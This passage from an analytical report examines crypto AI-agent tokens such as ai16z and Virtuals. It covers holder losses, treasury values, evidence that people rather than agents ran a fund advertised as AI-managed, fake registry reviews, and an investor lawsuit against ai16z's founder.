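| Seven others | 81,642 | $0 to −$21.05 | 37.2% to 83.7% | −$54 million |

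Most of the headline loss comes from Aiccelerate DAO, another project that used ElizaOS, even though it had only about 1 percent of the wallets. Holders of ai16z, by far the largest token, almost broke even as a group, but some still lost money, because trading a token mostly moves money from one holder to another. The top 1 percent of profitable ai16z wallets (844 wallets) took 83.6 percent of the gains.

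Across all 11 projects, the top 1 percent of winning wallets took 81.4 percent of the gains. These 2,590 wallets made $1.81 billion, an average of about $700,000 each. Total gains were therefore about $2.2 billion and total losses about $2.4 billion. The average losing wallet was down about $4,200, but the median results show that most wallets lost very little, so a minority must have lost a lot.

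Yu and colleagues compare this pattern of payoffs to Ponzi and pyramid schemes, in which early participants gain at the expense of later ones. They stress that the comparison is not an accusation, since the projects did not necessarily promise fixed returns or rely on later buyers to pay earlier ones.

Agent tokens also fell much further than SOL. They lost 93 percent on average from their highs, while SOL's largest fall over the study period was 54 percent.

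### The treasuries

Together, the projects' treasuries were up $34.3 million on paper, while their token holders were down. But Truth Terminal's treasury lost money while its holders gained, and several smaller treasuries also lost money. Each treasury held a mixture of other tokens, so its results had no fixed connection to those of the project's own token holders.

The $34.3 million is also not necessarily money the projects still have. The method counts any fall in a balance as a sale at that day's price, even if the treasury only moved its tokens to another wallet. The paper lists $138,957 under management for ai16z on 30 November 2025, compared with $23 million at the peak.

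The token's market capitalisation of $2,717 million was about 118 times the treasury's peak value of $23 million, so each dollar of ai16z tokens had less than one cent of treasury assets behind it. Some of those assets were ai16z tokens. By comparison, listed companies that hold crypto trade at one to three times the value of their holdings. Buyers may also have been betting on the Eliza software, although they had no claim on it.

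For nearly all the agents in the study, the token peaked before the treasury did, often by days or weeks. Investors were therefore not bidding up the tokens in response to a record of successful trading.

### How far to trust the figures

The method's largest problem is that it does not distinguish purchases from transfers. If a team member received free tokens on the day of the peak, the study would count them as bought at the highest price and later record a large loss. This could account for some of Aiccelerate DAO's result, which includes a single wallet with a $56.7 million loss.

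One trader can also use many wallets, and a crypto exchange can hold thousands of customers' tokens in a single wallet. The paper describes no step for removing wallets that belong to exchanges or trading pools. Its biggest ai16z winner made $158.2 million, but according to the lawsuit, the most profitable trader had gained $39 million by 11 January. The exact totals are therefore doubtful, though only very large errors would mean that the typical holder made a profit.

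The profit analysis also leaves out Virtuals' agents. Every purchase went through VIRTUAL, so the researchers could not easily link a wallet's VIRTUAL to a particular agent. There is no comparable count of how holders of these agents' tokens fared.

The paper has several slips as well:

- It says that VaderAI's ratio of market capitalisation to treasury exceeded 10,000, but its own table gives about 5,200.
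- It puts holders' peak combined gains at $2.4 billion in some places and $3.85 billion in another.
- It says the median result was negative for every project, but for Lola and kotopia it was zero.
- Its abstract credits 81.4 percent of gains to the top 1 percent of wallets. They were the top 1 percent of winning wallets, or about 0.3 percent of the total.

### The market in 2026

The updated version of *Web3 × AI Agents*, a survey by Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), counted 979 tokens worth a total of $16.03 billion on 1 September 2026. About three-quarters of that value belongs to infrastructure projects such as NEAR and Bittensor, networks for software to run on, so the total is not evidence of a full recovery. The survey also followed 275 tokens from April 2025, after the crash. Their total value fell by another 36.4 percent, and about 71 percent of them still traded. New tokens kept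 appearing, most of them tiny, and the median token in the market was worth $234,397.

The tokens in CoinGecko's narrower AI-agent category were worth $2.78 billion in mid-2026. VIRTUAL accounted for $439 million of this and AIXBT's token for $23 million. VaderAI's token was worth $1.2 million, down from a peak of $143 million.

Many builders now do without a token. Shen and colleagues also searched for public code projects started after April 2025 and found 441 with no token. Developers had updated 266 of them within the previous six months.

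## Did the agents run the money, or did people?

The evidence suggests that people managed ai16z's money in its first months. AI Marc could not yet trade when the fund launched, and three months later Walters himself was selling tokens from the treasury. It is harder to establish how much trading any agent did after that, because a blockchain records payments but not who or what decided to make them.

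### The charge of "AI-washing"

ai16z's entry on Daos.fun advertised an "AI VC fund, fully managed by Marc AIndreessen". Within days of the launch, the crypto news outlet Protos said in *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* that Walters was in charge and that no fund on the site had an AI manager. Protos called this AI-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, and noted that Daos.fun was careful never to claim that agents owned or controlled any money.

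Some people took the slogan literally. Protos quotes one commenter who hailed the "First AI agent running a fund by itself". Another fund on the site, Sequoai Capital, was more candid and told buyers that it "may or may not use AI" to make its investments.

Protos confused ai16z's market capitalisation with its assets when it reported that the fund had lost two-thirds of its assets in a day, falling from about $96 million to $37 million. The treasury held only about $1 million. The fall hurt anyone who had bought at the top, but the fund itself did not lose $59 million.

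Protos also offered no record of trades or signatures showing that Walters was in control. Better evidence comes from the developers. On 25 October, the day after the launch, they were still adding the ability to swap tokens and wrote some of the code live during an audio session, according to ai16z's *X Space Notes*. The bot could already post on X every few hours without help. A large block of DegenAI tokens had moved into the fund for AI Marc to "eventually trade with". The agent could not yet swap tokens, so people had to make any trades at that stage.

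### Did the developers' notes excuse the slogan?

In fairness to the builders, they had described autonomy as a later phase. Their three-phase plan put live trading last, and elizaOS wrote on its page about AI Marc that the marketplace of trust would have "No actual token custody or trades at first." Anyone who followed the project closely could have known that the agent was not yet investing. The builders also held public question-and-answer sessions about what their product could not do, which people who set out to deceive investors don't usually do.

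But someone buying on Daos.fun saw the slogan and would have had to find notes on long audio sessions elsewhere. The phrase "fully managed" also describes a current arrangement. The launch statement made this worse by promising early autonomy.

The project's other descriptions of the fund varied. elizaOS's *ai16z FAQ* called it "conceptualized as being led by" an AI Andreessen, which is vague but defensible. ai16z's *FAQ and Support*, a version on a personal GitHub page, repeated that "autonomous investors" fully managed the fund. By January 2025 elizaOS was describing its agents' investment decisions in the present tense, as though the agents were already making them.

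A lawsuit against General Motors over statements about its Cruise robotaxis raised a similar question, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). A federal court in Michigan dismissed the claims about the phrases "fully driverless" and "fully autonomous", reasoning that investors would take them to mean that no safety driver sat in the car, which left room for some human involvement. The court did not dismiss claims about the chief executive's phrase "the human out of the loop", which could plausibly mean that the cars ran without any human input.

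The phrase that survived is probably closer to "fully managed". Managing a fund mainly means deciding what to buy and sell, so an agent that made none of those decisions was not managing it, even if people are allowed to fix bugs or approve payments. The notes are a good answer to a charge of secrecy, but they do little to rebut one of false advertising.

### Walters sells the donated tokens

The clearest case of a person running the money came at the end of January 2025, when Walters sold several other projects' tokens, which they had donated to ai16z's treasury as "tribute". The sales started a dispute about what the fund owed its partners.

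His defence appears in elizaOS (2025), a summary of the project's Discord chat apparently written by software. He described the sales as emergency measures to protect the ai16z token and pay for development, and argued that a DAO should be free to sell what it is given. The summary lists the project's annual costs as $3 million under one channel and $4 million under another.

Walters himself decided to sell, and the summary mentions neither a recommendation from AI Marc nor a vote by token holders. He may have been right, since the token's price had collapsed and the developers needed to be paid. The project had no clear rules for tribute tokens, and one participant called the system broken. At some point the project's FAQ had listed the voting interface as something the Daos.fun team was still building.

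People were running both the fund and its largest early investment, DegenAI. Walters proposed giving open-source contributors a basket of treasury tokens instead of direct payments. Members of the DegenAI holders' channel discussed the project's new human leader, who went by Rhota, and the roadmap he had written for the agent.

### What the survey of agents found

Yu and colleagues studied autonomy across the wider market, starting with about 1,900 AI-branded crypto projects. They classed 1,035 as trading or investment agents and selected 10 for closer study. Only three of the 10 actively traded with pooled funds: ai16z, Axelrod (an agent on Virtuals) and Alpha Arena. Two put users' money into passive strategies, such as lending it for interest. The other five gave advice or simulated trades. AIXBT, whose token had about 421,000 holders, was one of the advisers.

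Two of the three are weak examples. Alpha Arena, a live trading contest between language models, used its owner's money. Axelrod did trade, but its treasury peaked at $2,244, while its token reached a market capitalisation of $22.7 million.

The researchers chose the sample by hand, favouring the largest projects of each type, and do not claim it is representative. Three out of 10 is therefore not an estimate of the share of all agents that trade, but it does show that a project could become one of the best-known "investment agents" without investing anything.

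Four of the 10 projects had public wallet addresses, but the researchers could not confirm for any of them that an agent had made the trades on its own. If AI Marc's wallet buys a memecoin, the blockchain records the token, the amount and the time, but not whether a language model picked the token, a script followed a fixed rule, or a developer signed the purchase. Nobody can prove from the wallet alone that a person made the trades, either. The study lists ai16z as an "autonomous multi-agent trading system", but this presumably reflects how the project presented itself.

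The researchers also interviewed core contributors to both frameworks. The Eliza team told them that "LLMs [large language models] cannot trade well" without human insight and specialised information. The team's long-term aim was still the marketplace of trust, in which an agent would depend on human judgement even if it signed every trade itself.

The Virtuals team largely conceded the critics' point, saying that most agents on the platform were basic integrations (roughly, a language model connected to an outside service) and that there were "not a ton that are advanced execution level". It said the successful agents had developers who knew how to trade and were willing to put their names to the project, while purely technical teams struggled.

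Two interviews are too few to represent developers in general. But both teams had good reason to exaggerate what their agents could do, so their modesty is more believable. That modesty was also convenient for them, because blaming poor results on a lack of trading expertise takes some of the blame off the software.

### Could a better model have traded well?

Yu and colleagues cite several tests from late 2025 that support the Eliza team's opinion. In StockBench, most agents failed to beat an investor who bought the stocks in the Dow Jones index and held them for four months. AI-Trader covered American and Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies, and found that general intelligence did not carry over into trading skill. A third test, by Qian and colleagues, found that profits depended more on the system around the model, such as its tools and memory, than on the choice of model. This fits the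 Virtuals team's emphasis on who builds the agent.

A more encouraging result comes from Luo and colleagues, who built a group of cooperating agents to manage a portfolio drawn from the 30 largest crypto tokens. The group did better than single agents, though this is an easier test than beating the market.

These studies used models that are now at least a year old. Language models have improved a great deal since then, and the best ones may now be able to trade well. Four months is also a short time to separate skill from luck.

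Even a stronger model would have had trouble with the assets these agents preferred. The largest holdings of every treasury that Yu and colleagues examined included at least one token with a market capitalisation below $10 million. In such a small market, an agent's own trades move the price against it. Later progress also cannot make the claims of 2024 true. According to ai16z, DegenAI was then running on Llama 70B, a model far behind current ones.

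### Tokens and registrations are poor measures of working agents

Criticism also came from inside the crypto industry. Okoth (2025), in *Binance Founder Changpeng Zhao Says Only 0.05% of AI Agents Need Tokens*, reported that Zhao advised developers in April 2025 to make a really good agent first and launch a token only once there was demand for the product. Zhao did not oppose tokens in general, having founded one of the largest crypto exchanges, which earns fees when people trade them. His 0.05 percent figure was rhetorical, not a measurement.

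A crypto analyst known as Cato pointed out in the same debate that agents are expensive to develop and that investment firms push for quick profits. A token may then be the only way to fund the work. Zhao accepted that tokens are useful for raising money, as long as the developers keep building afterwards. The case of ai16z partly supports both sides, since its treasury helped pay for Eliza but token holders had no claim on the software.

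Large counts of agents are no better as evidence of working products. ERC-8004, a later registry meant to help agents find one another and judge which to trust, shows why. It opened on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon spread to other blockchains. Each registration creates an NFT that should point to a file describing the agent and its services.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

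| Blockchain | Registered agents | No link to a file | Valid file and at least one service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 53% | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 9% | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 37% | 15% |

By these percentages, only about 12,000 registrations, or 7 percent, had both a valid file and a service. The number with a working service may be lower, because the paper's detailed analysis counts services that the file declares, although its abstract refers to "live" services.

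Registering an agent is cheap, and one person can register many. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of the registered agents. About two-thirds of the agents with usable descriptions advertised trading or other financial functions, but many of these descriptions were copies. On BNB Smart Chain, 85 percent of them came from two templates.

The registry's ratings did not help much either. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated accounts. A fake review typically cost less than six cents. The registry also accepts scores far outside the usual range of 0 to 100, so a single review can ruin a simple average. The most-reviewed agent averaged 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

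The 7 percent figure for ERC-8004 does not apply directly to the 17,000 agents launched on Virtuals, which is a separate system. But the 17,000 figure is also a count of launches, and the Virtuals team's description of its agents suggests that far fewer did advanced work.

### *Pikabea v. Walters*

On 20 April 2026 Gorka Pikabea, an investor who lives in Spain, sued Walters, Eliza Labs, the DAO and a fourth named defendant, Sebastian Quinn-Watson, in a federal court in New York. He sued on behalf of everyone who had bought the ai16z token or its successor since the launch. ClaimDepot reports that his complaint identified at least 3,945 wallets with losses.

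Pikabea alleged that the project had falsely marketed itself as an autonomous fund when Walters and other insiders controlled it. Protos had made the same accusation in an article that the complaint cited. He also alleged that the defendants had used the names of Andreessen and his firm without permission to gain credibility. The defendants could point out that their FAQ denied any affiliation with the firm, but the name clearly attracted attention, and the firm later asked them to change it.

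Other allegations concerned two tokens named after Eliza. According to the complaint, Walters said publicly in November 2024 that the project would not create a new coin, although he had been working on one for at least two weeks. He released the new ELIZA token on 19 November, and its market capitalisation passed $80 million within an hour. An older token called eliza fell by about 87 percent. Pikabea also alleged that a wallet linked to "Logan", a managing partner of ai16z, had sold its holdings just before Walters's announcement.

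At the time, Walters claimed in The Block's *Competing AI agent tokens within ai16z community cause debate as prices whipsaw* that the makers of the first token had front-run his plans, launching early to profit from a release they expected. He tried to reduce the damage by giving new tokens to holders of the old one. His claim may explain why he launched a second token, but it does not address the alleged sale by an insider.

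The complaint also covered the dilution of holders during the 2025 token migration. It made six claims, including deceptive business practices, false advertising, negligent misrepresentation and unjust enrichment. None was for securities fraud, so Pikabea did not have to show that the token was a security.

The case ended in dismissal in July. Pikabea cannot bring the same claims again, but the rest of the proposed class still can. Walters said in August that the project had handed over its remaining treasury and available funds to settle. He called the claim "ridiculous" but said there was no money to fight it, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026).

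No court ruled on the facts, and the settlement does not show that the allegations were true, because a defendant who is short of money may settle even a weak case. The developers' own notes are good evidence that people controlled the early fund. The claims about insider sales would need evidence of who owned the wallets and what the owners knew when they sold.

The ABA Journal reports similar accusations in a proposed investor class action against the founders of Zerebro, another agent project whose token is in the profit study by Yu and colleagues. The plaintiff alleges that the founders promoted fake AI, manipulated the market and staged one founder's death to distract from questions about insider trading.

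### Walters changes his mind

In October 2024, Walters wanted agents to hold and invest money beyond their developers' control. A year later, he was advising people not to give an agent "a bunch of money". The Eliza team made a similar point to Yu and colleagues, telling them that models could not trade well without human help.

By August 2026 he had turned against the token as well. He declared it dead, announced that the foundation behind it was closing, and told holders to expect no buybacks or other support. He complained that gambling and endless grievances dominated the token's community. He vowed never to let a token "come close to Eliza again" and said he could start over because he owned the project's intellectual property. He still plans to build AI agents as open-source software, without a token.
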